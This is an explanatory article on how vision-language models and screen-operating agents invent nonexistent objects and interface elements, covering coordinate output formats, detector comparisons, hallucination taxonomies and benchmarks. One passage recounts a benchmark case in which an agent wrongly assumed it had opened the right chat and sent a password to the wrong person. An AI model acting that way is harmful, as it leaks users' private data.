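# Element Existence Hallucination: How Vision-Language Models Invent Objects and Interface Elements

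## How vision-language models name, locate and click on things

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a user can ask one to locate "November 17" on a calendar screen and get the date's coordinates. The model may give coordinates even when the date isn't on the screen.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) use this case as an illustration in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (GUI stands for graphical user interface). It is an example of element existence hallucination, in which a model treats an element as present when its input does not contain it. An "element" is anything a model can name or point to, such as a dog in a photograph or a button on a screen.

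The older term "object hallucination" comes from image captioning. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) applied it to captions such as one that described a woman sitting on a bench when the photograph showed no bench. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) extended the term to the larger models that followed, and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for object detection. Work on programs that operate a screen sometimes uses "hallucination" more loosely. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it means any systematic error of location. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a suite for diagnosing hallucinations in such programs.

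### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025). The encoder cuts the image into a grid of squares, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the square shows. The connector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary.

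The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes the connector in a widely used model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. If each feature comes from a 16-by-16-pixel square, a token would cover 32 by 32 pixels, and a 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot would become about 2,000 tokens. A 24-pixel toolbar icon would take up less than one token's area.

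*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen 2.5 models, visual vectors enter the language model's context the same way word vectors do, and the model attends to both together. The language model has already learned from large amounts of text before Qwen connects it to images. Qwen first trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then trains all three parts jointly on about a trillion more.

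The design is still in use. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundingPI*, built a model on it that specialises in locating things, and they write the probability of an answer Y, given an image I and a query P, as a product over its tokens:

p(Y | I, P) = p(y₁ | V, P) × p(y₂ | V, P, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, P, y₁, y₂) × …

Here V stands for the visual vectors and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer. Each token depends on the picture, the question and whatever the model has already written. The formula does not guarantee that the picture outweighs the other two. If the question names a date, that name is part of the input from which the model computes its answer.

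### Coordinates as text

A bounding box is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around an element. It is defined by the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, four numbers in all. Qwen3-VL writes these on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. Suppose a date on a 1920-by-1080 calendar screen runs from pixel 960 to 1056 across and from 270 to 324 down. Dividing each coordinate by the screen's width or height and multiplying by 1000 gives the string [500, 250, 550, 300], which is the model's entire answer.

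Treating location as language goes back at least to *Pix2seq*, a Google system that described each object in a photograph with five tokens, four for the corner coordinates and one for the category (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021). A typical output begins 327 370 653 444 1001, where 1001 stands for a category, and the model continues with the other objects until it produces a token that ends the sequence.

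Later models differ in how they write coordinates. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo et al., 2025) distinguishes models that write a pixel position such as 1921 digit by digit, as 1, 9, 2, 1, from models that first convert positions to a scale of 1,000 steps. Some models that use this scale still write the positions in ordinary digits. Others, including the paper's own model, Rex-Omni, reserve a token for each step, so a box takes four tokens instead of the 15 needed to spell it out in digits.

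Models also write clicks as text. UI-TARS-1.5, a model that operates screens, receives an instruction and a screenshot. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of how easily such models break, shows that the model replies with a line of reasoning followed by an action such as click(start_box='(x1,y1)'), where x1 and y1 stand for numbers. A separate program reads this line and moves the pointer.

These formats do not require a box to contain an object. Any four values in range and in the right order make a valid box, and even reversed corners can be fixed. *CoME-VL* (2026) describes a model that writes a box as an opening marker, four coordinates and a closing marker, with a rule that swaps the corners if they are reversed and trims the box to the edges of the image. The rule corrects only the geometry and does not check whether the box contains an object.

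Some formats provide a way to report absence. Rex-Omni and GroundingPI both write "None" in place of coordinates when the image lacks the requested category. But the model has to choose "None" over a thousand coordinate tokens in the same vocabulary, and once it has written a first coordinate, the format requires the rest of the box. Other formats don't allow the model to report absence. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues use for locating elements requires the output to be "only [x1,y1,x2,y2]", so a model that follows it exactly cannot report that the date is missing.

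Writing coordinates as text is not the only cause of the problem. In *Jag*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapted a small Qwen model to compute all four box coordinates at once, without generating any text, and it runs almost 20 times as fast as the original. But its final layer turns every pair of image and description into four numbers between 0 and 1, so it always returns one box.

### What a conventional detector does instead

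Object detection, the task of finding every instance of certain categories in an image, is older than vision-language models. The usual detection systems start with far too many candidates and discard most of them. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, keeps about 300 candidate regions per image, according to *LMM-Det* (2025). The detector gives each candidate a confidence score for each category, merges near-duplicates and drops whatever scores below a threshold. If three candidates for "chair" score 0.91, 0.35 and 0.12 and the threshold is 0.42, one chair remains. If the room has no chair, ideally every candidate scores below the threshold and the output is an empty list, so the detector doesn't need to be taught a special answer for that case.

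A detector's raw output still contains many false positives, which are boxes that match no real object of the stated category. *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of system on aerial photographs and finds that conventional detectors do badly if every box counts equally, because many of their boxes are low-confidence false positives. Filtering boxes by confidence score removes these.

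Researchers usually decide whether a predicted box matches the true one by calculating intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800, so the overlap is 0.67. Most tests accept 0.5 or more. An error of 50 pixels would reduce the overlap to 0.33, and the box would fail. If the button does not exist, there is no true box to compare with, so any predicted box is a false positive, however plausible its position.

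Two further measures, precision and recall, summarise a whole set of boxes. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real element, and recall is the share of real elements that some box matches. If a screen holds ten elements and a model reports eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 60 percent, and it has two false positives.

Jiang and colleagues compared both kinds of system on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. For each detector they chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. A selection of their results, at an overlap of 0.5:

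| Model | Type | Score threshold | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 0.42 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| DETR | Detector | 0.78 | 59.6 | 73.9 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector | 0.37 | 62.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-language model | none | 55.4 | 75.8 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | Vision-language model | none | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Rex-Omni | Vision-language model | none | 68.1 | 76.3 |

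The better vision-language models perform comparably to detectors on this test. But they lack the threshold, which a detector's user can raise to get fewer false positives but more missed objects. The test also doesn't measure how often models invent categories, because Jiang and colleagues asked the vision-language models only about categories that were in the photograph and discarded the detectors' boxes for any others. A model could score well and still draw a box whenever someone asked it to find an object that wasn't there.

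Vision-language models do not by default attach a confidence score to a box, as Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) point out in *DetPO*. *SafeGround* (2026) reports the same of models that locate elements on screens. This is partly because the output does not show the probability that the model computes for every token it writes. In Pix2seq, Chen and colleagues used the probability of the category token to rank the boxes. Gare and colleagues improved detection by asking models to state a score for each box, although the stated scores were sometimes poorly calibrated, meaning they did not track how often the boxes were right.

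Without a threshold, the number of boxes depends on when the model stops writing. *LMM-Det* reports a trained model that stopped after about seven boxes per image, which was also the average in its training annotations. Gare and colleagues, who worked with less familiar material such as X-rays and aerial images, saw the opposite fault, too many boxes. Jiang and colleagues' explanation would cover both faults. In ordinary supervised training, the model always continues from a correct partial answer and the annotation already fixes the number of boxes, so the model isn't trained to determine the number itself.

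### Grounding, parsing and acting

Grounding means turning a description of an element into its coordinates. The description may name the element ("the search icon") or state its function ("play the next song"). Models do this well but far from perfectly. GroundingPI averages 73.68 percent across 34 benchmarks for grounding and related tasks, slightly above the 71.54 percent of GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that the classic version of the task assumes each description fits exactly one object in the image, and that only a newer, generalised version allows for several objects or none.

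To locate something on a screen, a model often has to give only a point. *SafeGround* treats such a model as a function that takes a screenshot and an instruction and returns a position, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's true region. Such a function returns a position even when the instruction names something the screen does not show.

Parsing is the broader task of listing all the elements on a screen with their meanings and positions. The model is given no target, so it must identify which elements are present. Zhang and colleagues score parsing by the precision and recall of the listed boxes, and separately rate how well the stated functions of the matched elements agree with their true functions.

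A screen-operating agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task such as booking a meeting. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a history of the steps so far and an observation, which is whatever information it is given about the current screen. The model responds with an action, software executes it, and the next observation is taken from the changed screen. *Aria-UI* (2024) documents a prompt for one such model that follows this pattern closely. It gives the overall task, the past steps and the current screenshot, in that order, then requests the coordinates of the next element.

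The actions a model can take matter as much as the format of its coordinates. UI-TARS-1.5 can type, scroll, wait or call the user as well as click, so it has alternatives when the target button is not in view. GTA1, another model in *GUI-Perturbed*, is asked only for a single point. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit warn that one grounding error can stall an agent and make the whole task fail.

Agents observe the screen mainly through screenshots or accessibility trees, and some use both. With a screenshot, the model has to work out from the pixels what the screen contains. An accessibility tree is a structured text list of the screen's elements, which browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers and similar aids. An entry might give an element's role, label and number (button, "Save", 14). According to Zhang and colleagues, SeeClick was the first model to locate elements and navigate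 from screenshots alone.

The choice affects what happens to an invented element. An agent that reads the tree can name its target by number, and if it asks for element 57 on a screen with 40 entries, the software can reject the request. If the agent instead clicks at a point on a screenshot, the software will carry out the click whether or not there is a button there. But a tree is only as complete as the application's developers made it, and it may be missing controls that the application paints directly as graphics.

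## What counts as inventing an element

When an agent clicks on an empty patch of screen, it may have aimed at a real button and missed, or aimed at a button that was never there. The click alone doesn't show which. Separating these errors requires an exact definition of an invented element, and researchers define it differently.

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) uses "existence hallucination" for the most basic error, wrongly stating that an object is in an image. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a broader class called "category", which includes both nonexistent and incorrect object categories. It would cover both describing a bench on an empty lawn and calling a cat a dog.

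### HalluClear's eight types

Jin and colleagues make finer distinctions in HalluClear. They collected failures of screen agents on public datasets of phone tasks and grouped similar cases into eight types, four of perception and four of reasoning.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Screenshot state | The agent misreads the condition of the screen as a whole | It starts work while the page is still loading |
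| Perception | Element existence | The agent treats a nonexistent element as present | It clicks a back arrow in an empty corner |
| Perception | Element attribute | The agent mistakes an element's appearance, function or way of working | It clicks a button when it should move a slider to adjust the tint |
| Perception | Element relation | The agent misjudges where an element is or how it relates to others | It means to click "Continue listening" but hits an inactive area |
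| Reasoning | Instruction | The agent ignores the instruction for the current step | Told to click the first slide, it tries to open the settings |
| Reasoning | Context | The agent contradicts its history, its permitted actions or its own reasoning | It types text that differs from the text in the instruction |
| Reasoning | Logic | The agent's conclusion does not follow | It decides to go back in order to reach meeting information, though nothing connects the two |
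| Reasoning | Fact | The agent lacks outside knowledge and fills the gap | Asked for the weather in Paris, it picks Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile |

A ninth label, "no fatal hallucination", covers correct steps and steps with only harmless slips.

Jin and colleagues equate "element existence" with the "category" class of Bai and colleagues, but the two match only loosely. If an agent mistakes a real icon for something else, HalluClear classifies the error as "element attribute". Counting misnamed objects as existence errors or as attribute errors can change the measured rates considerably. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores the two kinds of error separately and reports hallucination rates for Qwen3-VL-8B of 14.0 percent on existence and 28.6 percent on attributes.

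### How annotators choose a label

One bad click can fit several types, so Jin and colleagues wrote a labelling protocol and applied it themselves. They give each case up to three labels, joined with "and" when the agent made separate errors in different places, and with "or" when a single error has more than one reasonable explanation.

The annotators decided whether an agent had invented an element by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. If the reasoning refers to an element that is on the screen, the agent probably made an attribute or relation error. One agent meant to click a real "three dots" icon but clicked empty space, which is a relation error. Another tried to click the "Layers" button on a map but clicked elsewhere on the map, and its reasoning did not describe the button. The annotators could not tell whether it had misidentified the button, got its location wrong or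 failed to act on its reasoning, so they allowed all three labels. When a similar agent described the button's shape correctly, they ruled out misidentification.

The reverse error, missing an element that is there, is also labeled "attribute". Jin and colleagues argue that the agent is usually looking for a specific element, comes across it and misreads it, which is different from making something up. This may not be true of every miss, since an icon smaller than one visual token might barely register. But classifying misses this way reserves the "existence" label for elements that are absent.

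Some cases are ambiguous even when the agent's reasoning is available. In one example, an agent was asked to select the squares with cars in a CAPTCHA (a picture puzzle meant to keep out bots) and picked a square with no cars. The agent misread an element's content if the puzzle is treated as a single interface element, but it invented a car if the puzzle is treated as a photograph.

The labels are also not fully independent of the models that later use them, because annotators re-examined a case when several judge models repeatedly disagreed with its label, and could add the judges' answer if they all found it reasonable. Even so, the type of hallucination was harder to judge than its presence. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave an acceptable type in about 81 percent of cases, compared with about 90 percent when it only had to say whether there was a hallucination.

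The protocol has a more basic limit. It needs written reasoning, and many grounding models output nothing but coordinates.

### The back arrow

HalluClear's main example of an invented element comes from Qwen2.5-VL. The task was to return to the previous screen of a phone app. The model's output described a back arrow at the bottom left, and the model tried to click it, but that corner was empty. The right action was the system's back command, which the prompt listed among the available buttons. Jin and colleagues had trained a model to describe the screen before acting. Its output stated that no back button was visible, and it used the command.

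Qwen2.5-VL's click was wrong only because the back arrow did not exist. When the instruction is "Go back to the previous screen", Jin and colleagues accept a click on a real back arrow, even if the dataset's reference answer is the system command. They require a click when the instruction is "Click on the back button on the screen".

### The formal definition

Jin and colleagues also define hallucination mathematically. An action aₜ is "δ-hallucinated" if it meets two conditions:

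π(aₜ | s̃ₜ) > π(a* | s̃ₜ)

Q(s̃ₜ, a*) − Q(s̃ₜ, aₜ) > δ

The symbols mean the following:

- s̃ₜ is the information the agent has at step t: the user's task, the current observation and the history of earlier steps.
- π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π(aₜ | s̃ₜ) is the probability that it gives to action aₜ.
- Q(s̃ₜ, aₜ) is the value of the action, meaning the average reward to expect if the agent takes it now and from then on acts as well as its information allows.
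- a* is the action with the highest value.
- δ is the tolerance, a positive number that sets how large a shortfall in value has to be before it counts.

The agent hallucinates when it prefers an action whose value is lower than that of the best available action by more than the tolerance, δ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing the task within a step limit earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. The back command has a value of 0.90, while clicking the empty corner has a value of 0.75 because it wastes a step. If the policy gives the click a probability of 0.6 and the command 0.3, and δ is 0.1, the click is a hallucination because its value is 0.15 lower than the command's, which exceeds δ.

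The value depends on what the agent could know. A dataset may include information the agent never received, such as a page's underlying code or a record of what happened next. Two situations can look identical on screen but call for different actions, so no agent that sees only the screen can always choose correctly. Jin and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the best policy that uses the same information. Nobody can compute that policy in practice, so human experts with the same limited view stand in for it.

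This is a fair standard for judging agents, but it does not distinguish invented elements from other errors. It applies to any sufficiently bad action that the agent prefers to the best one, such as choosing Parinacota instead of Paris. The agent does not have to be especially confident either, since a probability of 0.06 for the bad action and 0.05 for the best one would be enough.

The definition can also miss an invented element. If there is no step limit and clicking the empty corner does nothing, the agent can use the back command next. Both actions then have a value of 0.90 and the shortfall is zero, so the definition doesn't count the click as a hallucination, even though the arrow doesn't exist. The formula also doesn't apply naturally to a caption or a list of elements, where no later reward depends on the answer.

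A definition of element existence hallucination has to depend on what the model claims, regardless of the consequences. The model's output must state or imply that an element is present in the current observation when it is not.

### Claiming and mentioning

A caption can mention an object without asserting that it is in the image. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) sorted 25,497 object mentions in captions by whether the caption asserts that the object is in the image and whether it is there. They count a mention as a hallucination only if the caption asserts that an absent object is present. "A bench for people to sit on" does not assert that there are people in the image, "no cars are visible" denies that there are cars, and "possibly a remote control" is a guess. CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues' measure for captions, ignores this distinction and counted about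 half of mentions like these as hallucinations.

The same applies to an agent's reasoning. "There may be a Save button further down" is a guess, and scrolling down to check is a sensible response. But if an agent writes "the back arrow is probably at the bottom left" and then clicks there, it has acted as if the arrow exists, despite the "probably".

### Confusion and fabrication

Zhang and colleagues make a different distinction in GUI-HalluBench, a set of 2,000 test cases for grounding on screens. In a confusion error, the target is on the screen but the model picks something similar, such as "Table Tennis" when the user asked for "Tennis". In a fabrication, the model gives coordinates for a target that is not on the screen, such as a "Bus Ticket" icon. About 60 percent of the cases test for fabrication. In those cases, the requested element must suit the screen's theme but be missing from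 a human-checked list of the screen's contents.

Only fabrication is an existence error, but it can be hard to distinguish from an attribute error. One GUI-HalluBench test screen shows a phone's control centre with a lock icon that appears to control screen rotation. The annotators chose a nonexistent "Security Lock" icon as the target. If a model answers with the position of the rotation lock, GUI-HalluBench counts this as a fabrication because the target is absent. HalluClear's protocol would classify it as an attribute error if the agent's reasoning referred to the rotation lock.

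The request is the better guide here. The user asked for a security lock, so giving any coordinates amounts to claiming that the lock is there, which is false even if the model mistook a real icon for it. A fabrication rate will therefore include some cases of mistaken identity. It can also include answers that invent nothing, such as irrelevant ones, because Zhang and colleagues accept a refusal only if the answer contains no coordinates and makes clear that the element is missing or that the model can't locate it.

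### Hallucinated and merely wrong actions

Many wrong clicks don't involve an invented element. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation, and clicking a nonexistent button is one of the paper's examples of unfaithfulness to the observation. An agent that doesn't know the software and picks buttons at random is wrong but is not hallucinating. The paper also has a middle category, "incomplete" actions, for an agent that keeps looking for a missing field without inventing it or reporting that it is missing.

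The two schemes classify errors caused by missing knowledge differently. *MIRAGE-Bench* lists a lack of domain knowledge among the causes of actions that are wrong but not hallucinated, while HalluClear has a hallucination type for missing facts about the world. This difference matters little for invented elements, because both schemes check those against the observation.

An invented element doesn't always lead to a wrong action. An agent might describe a banner that isn't there and then click the correct button. HalluClear would label this "no fatal hallucination" because the error did not affect the decision. The agent still treated an absent element as present, so a count based on actions will miss some inventions.

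### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to press "Submit", but the button is below the visible part of the page. If the agent works from a screenshot and clicks a point on the current screen as if the button were there, it has hallucinated the button, because its observation doesn't contain the button even though the page does. Scrolling down to look for the button is not a hallucination. Acting on the button is also not a hallucination if the agent reads an accessibility tree that lists it, because the agent's observation then contains the button even though the screen doesn't show it.

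A button covered by a pop-up is a similar case. If the pop-up hides the button completely and the agent clicks where it used to be, the agent has treated the button as present when the screenshot doesn't contain it. An agent that remembers the button and closes the pop-up first has made no error. If part of the button still shows, the button is present, and an agent that clicks it without dealing with the pop-up has misread the state of the screen.

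The definition refers to the *current* observation because a click takes effect on the screen as it is now. The agent's input may still include an earlier screenshot showing a button that has since disappeared. If the agent clicks that button anyway, this is an existence hallucination, even though the agent may have remembered the button rather than guessed that it was there. A related case in *MIRAGE-Bench* is not an existence hallucination. An agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, failed, and remained in its chat with Mike Chen. It assumed that it had succeeded and sent Mark's password to Mike. The message box was real, so the agent was wrong about the state of the screen but had not invented an element.

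Misnaming an icon that is on the screen is usually an attribute error. If a model lists everything on a screen and labels a printer icon "fax", the coordinates in that entry show which icon the label refers to, and correcting the name would make the entry true. This differs from the security lock example, where the user's request determined which element was at issue. A caption gives no coordinates, so "a dog" in a description of a cat photograph could be a misnamed cat or an extra animal. Hsu and colleagues would count it as a hallucination either way, because the caption describes a dog that is not in the photograph.

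A model makes a relation error when it correctly names an element on the screen but gives the wrong coordinates. The agent that missed the three dots was right that the icon existed. If the icon had not been on the screen, any coordinates would have been wrong, and the answer would have been an existence hallucination.

Agents in *MIRAGE-Bench* often refer to elements by identifier, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues mention that an agent might call for "339" when the button's identifier is "a339". They suggest that the other identifiers on the page, mostly plain numbers, could cause the slip. They call this a hallucination but left such cases out of their main test settings as too ambiguous. If the agent's reasoning describes the real button, the agent has miscopied an identifier rather than invented a button, even if no element 339 exists. This is closest to HalluClear's context error. If the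 reasoning describes a button that appears nowhere in the tree, the error is an existence hallucination.

Whether a cat on a poster counts as an invention depends on how the model describes it. "A poster of a cat" is correct. "A cat is sitting by the wall" misdescribes something that is in the picture, so it is an attribute error, like the misnamed icon. A test that counts only live animals may still score it as an invention. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, similarly doesn't count things inside posters, screens or mirrors as real unless the question is about them.

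Whether an object is in a picture sometimes depends on how you define the word for it. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked 500 photographs from a common yes-or-no test of object hallucination and found such cases, including whether a teddy bear is a bear. They marked 13.8 percent of the questions with an official answer of "yes" as ambiguous, and 4.3 percent of those with "no", and removed them from the test.

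## Classifying the errors a model makes when detecting objects

HalluClear sorts the mistakes of agents that operate screens into eight types. Researchers who work with photographs classify errors differently, and the label for an invented object depends partly on whether the model wrote a sentence or drew a box.

In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by visual skill. They argue that testing only whether an object is present treats all hallucinations alike, although the underlying failures could lie in different skills. Their benchmark, VHBench-10, groups ten subtypes of error under four standard computer-vision tasks: detection (finding objects), segmentation (tracing their outlines), localization (placing them) and classification (labelling them). By their count, these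 four areas make up 81 percent of the annotations in mainstream vision datasets.

### The ten subtypes of VHBench-10

The detection group has three subtypes:

- **Category hallucination:** the model reports an object category that is absent from the image. The picture shows only a beach and the sea, but the model reports "a man surfing".
- **Counting hallucination:** the model gets the number of objects wrong. It describes three cats as "two cats playing".
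- **Occlusion hallucination:** the model judges a whole object from partial evidence. It sees parts of a tyre and infers a complete car.

Category hallucination is element existence hallucination in a photograph. The other two error types overlap with it only in some cases. A model that reports four cats when there are three has invented a cat, but in the paper's example the model leaves one out. A model that infers a car from a tyre has invented the car if the tyre is leaning against a shed, but not if the rest of the car is behind a wall.

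The other groups contain seven subtypes:

| Group | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Text | Reading "Cloud" as "Clown" |
| Segmentation | Shape | Describing a four-sided table as circular |
| Localization | Absolute positioning | Placing a tree on the wrong side of the image |
| Localization | Relative positioning | Putting a car in front of a pedestrian when it is behind |
| Classification | Color | Describing a red car as blue |
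| Classification | Action | Describing someone who is holding a basketball as dunking it |
| Classification | Relative interaction | Describing two people in conversation as shaking hands |

Wang and colleagues use "segmentation" for any error about fine structure, although in computer vision the word normally means marking which pixels belong to an object.

The scheme has no clear place for a cat described as a dog. The paper describes misclassifying an entire object as a classification error, but the three classification subtypes cover only colours, actions and interactions. In a sample from the dataset, a caption that calls banana slices strawberries is labelled "category", so this subtype appears to cover both added and misnamed objects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that about 20 percent of realistic cases are hard to fit into any of the ten subtypes.

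### Planting errors in captions

To build the test, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 images with detailed captions from an existing dataset and wrote ten prompts, one per subtype. They used each prompt to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check whether the caption contained anything of the relevant kind and, if so, change only that. A picture without any writing in it produced no text error, for example, so an image could yield zero to ten false captions. The result was about 10,000 triples, each containing an image, its true caption and a caption with one injected error.

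The injected errors were not always limited to one type. One sample picture shows bread with dark chocolate spread and banana slices on a white plate. The false caption for colour changes the chocolate to white and the plate to black, but it also changes the bananas to kiwis and the almond milk to coconut milk. A model could reject this caption because of the kiwis, even if it missed the colour errors.

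The test compares how probable the model finds the two captions. It uses perplexity, which for a caption of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token, given the image and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. The model makes an error if the true caption has the higher perplexity of the two. With perplexities of 5.2 for the true caption and 5.0 for the false one, it has preferred the false caption. Random choice would produce an error rate of 50 percent.

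Wang and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and replaced its vision encoder each time. CLIP, the original encoder, learned from images paired with text. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SAM specialises in outlining objects and Vary in reading text, while ConvNext and EVA-02 are general-purpose encoders. The error rates, in percent:

| Subtype | CLIP | ConvNext | DINOv2 | EVA-02 | SAM | Vary | VisionWeaver |
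|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 2.04 | 2.21 | 2.81 | 3.47 | 4.47 | 4.96 | 1.49 |
| Counting | 7.25 | 3.76 | 4.16 | 5.50 | 4.97 | 5.64 | 3.36 |
| Occlusion | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.71 | 2.26 | 1.81 | 2.71 | 1.81 |
| Text | 9.43 | 8.36 | 14.29 | 10.24 | 16.17 | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Shape | 4.30 | 1.31 | 1.68 | 2.06 | 1.87 | 1.78 | 0.84 |
| Absolute positioning | 11.02 | 11.19 | 8.09 | 7.23 | 11.19 | 14.11 | 6.37 |
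| Relative positioning | 10.27 | 8.41 | 6.99 | 8.93 | 8.93 | 9.82 | 5.43 |
| Color | 4.39 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 3.03 | 11.50 | 0.31 |
| Action | 4.73 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| Relative interaction | 6.82 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 1.75 |

The encoders fail in different ways. Among the single encoders, CLIP has the lowest error rate on category and the highest on six of the other nine subtypes. DINOv2 does best on colour and action but poorly on text. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to training, saying that CLIP's training on captioned images favours the overall content of a scene, while DINOv2's preserves more fine detail.

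Some of these differences are large, such as Vary's 11.50 percent on colour against DINOv2's 1.11, but CLIP's lead over ConvNext on category is small. Each image provides at most one false caption per subtype, so there are at most 2,000 category cases, and the gap between the two models is three or four captions. Vary ties with ConvNext for the lowest error rate on text, but Vary's error rate on text is higher than its rate on six of the other nine subtypes.

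### Combining encoders

VisionWeaver, the model in the last column, is Wang and colleagues' attempt to use the encoders' different strengths together. CLIP first turns the image into one summary vector, I_C, and a set of patch vectors, I_P, one for each square of the image. A small network f, the router, computes a score for each of the other five encoders from the summary vector. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the weighted features Zᵢ of the five encoders are then added to CLIP's:

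w = softmax(f(I_C))

Î = I_P + Σ wᵢZᵢ

For a photograph of a shop sign, the router might give Vary a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1 (these numbers are made up). The language model still receives 576 visual vectors, as it would from CLIP alone, so the extra processing time is small. Processing the input takes about 99 milliseconds instead of 51, out of a total of about 1.2 seconds per caption. The router uses only the image, so the weights are the same whether the user asks about the sign's text or its colour.

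VisionWeaver has the lowest error rate on eight of the ten subtypes and ties for the lowest on the other two. It also helps on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Accuracy rises from 87.7 to 89.5 percent with the small language model Llama3.2-3B and from 85.7 to 87.7 percent with another, Qwen2.5-3B.

How much of this gain comes from the router depends on the language model. With Qwen2.5-3B, combining the encoders without the router left accuracy at 85.7 percent, so the router accounts for the whole gain. With Llama3.2-3B, adding up the features of four encoders (CLIP, ConvNext, EVA-02 and SAM) worked about as well as using the router. This sum reached 89.6 percent accuracy on POPE. Wang and colleagues also averaged a POPE score with accuracy on AutoHallusion, a benchmark of images designed to provoke hallucinations, and on this combined measure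 the sum scored 68.4 and VisionWeaver 68.5. Adding up the features of all six encoders scored 67.9, so the router's main benefit with this language model may be that nobody has to work out in advance which encoders to leave out.

### What a preference between captions can show

In the VHBench-10 test, the model never writes its own caption. It might assign a higher probability to the true caption in every pair and still invent an object when it describes the same picture in its own words, because that object may differ from the one GPT-4o-mini added to the false caption. A model might also assign a slightly higher probability to "a man surfing" than to the true caption but never write either.

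Hallucination rates can be much higher in tests where models answer questions. Five later LLaVA models hallucinated in 21.5 to 24.0 percent of the existence cases in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the single encoders on VHBench-10's category subtype. The models and images also differ, so the test method may account for only part of the gap.

The rates are also hard to compare between subtypes. In the picture of the bread, the false caption for relative position mostly swaps "left" with "right" and "behind" with "in front of", while the false caption for category changes the food, from the spread to the fruit. Two nearly identical captions tend to have similar perplexities, so a small bias in the model can reverse their order. This could partly explain why positioning errors are more common than category errors in the table. Wording also matters, because a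 planted sentence that reads awkwardly may be improbable whatever the picture shows.

The results do support the narrower finding that changing the encoder changes which false captions a model prefers. They don't show how much the language model contributes to inventions. The test also doesn't produce bounding boxes, so it cannot show whether a model that accepts the surfer has mistaken a rock for a man or has no part of the image it would identify as the surfer.

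### The errors of a conventional detector

Boxes make that distinction possible, at least in part. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sorted detector errors into six types by comparing predicted boxes with the true ones. They use intersection over union, the measure of overlap described earlier, with two thresholds:

| TIDE error | Overlap with a true box | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | At least 0.5 | Wrong |
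| Localization | 0.1 to 0.5 | Right |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.5 | Wrong |
| Duplicate | At least 0.5, but another box already matches the object | Right |
| Background | At most 0.1 with every true box | Any |
| Missed | A real object that the detector did not find, unless a classification or localization error already accounts for it | None |

The background error is the nearest equivalent to an invented object. Bolya and colleagues even describe the remedy as suppressing the "hallucinated" detection.

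Correcting one type of error and recalculating mean average precision shows how much that type matters. This standard score averages a detector's precision across recall levels and object categories. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, scores 61.7 out of 100 on COCO at an overlap of 0.5. Removing all background errors would add 4.1 points, less than correcting the localization errors (6.2) or the missed objects (7.0).

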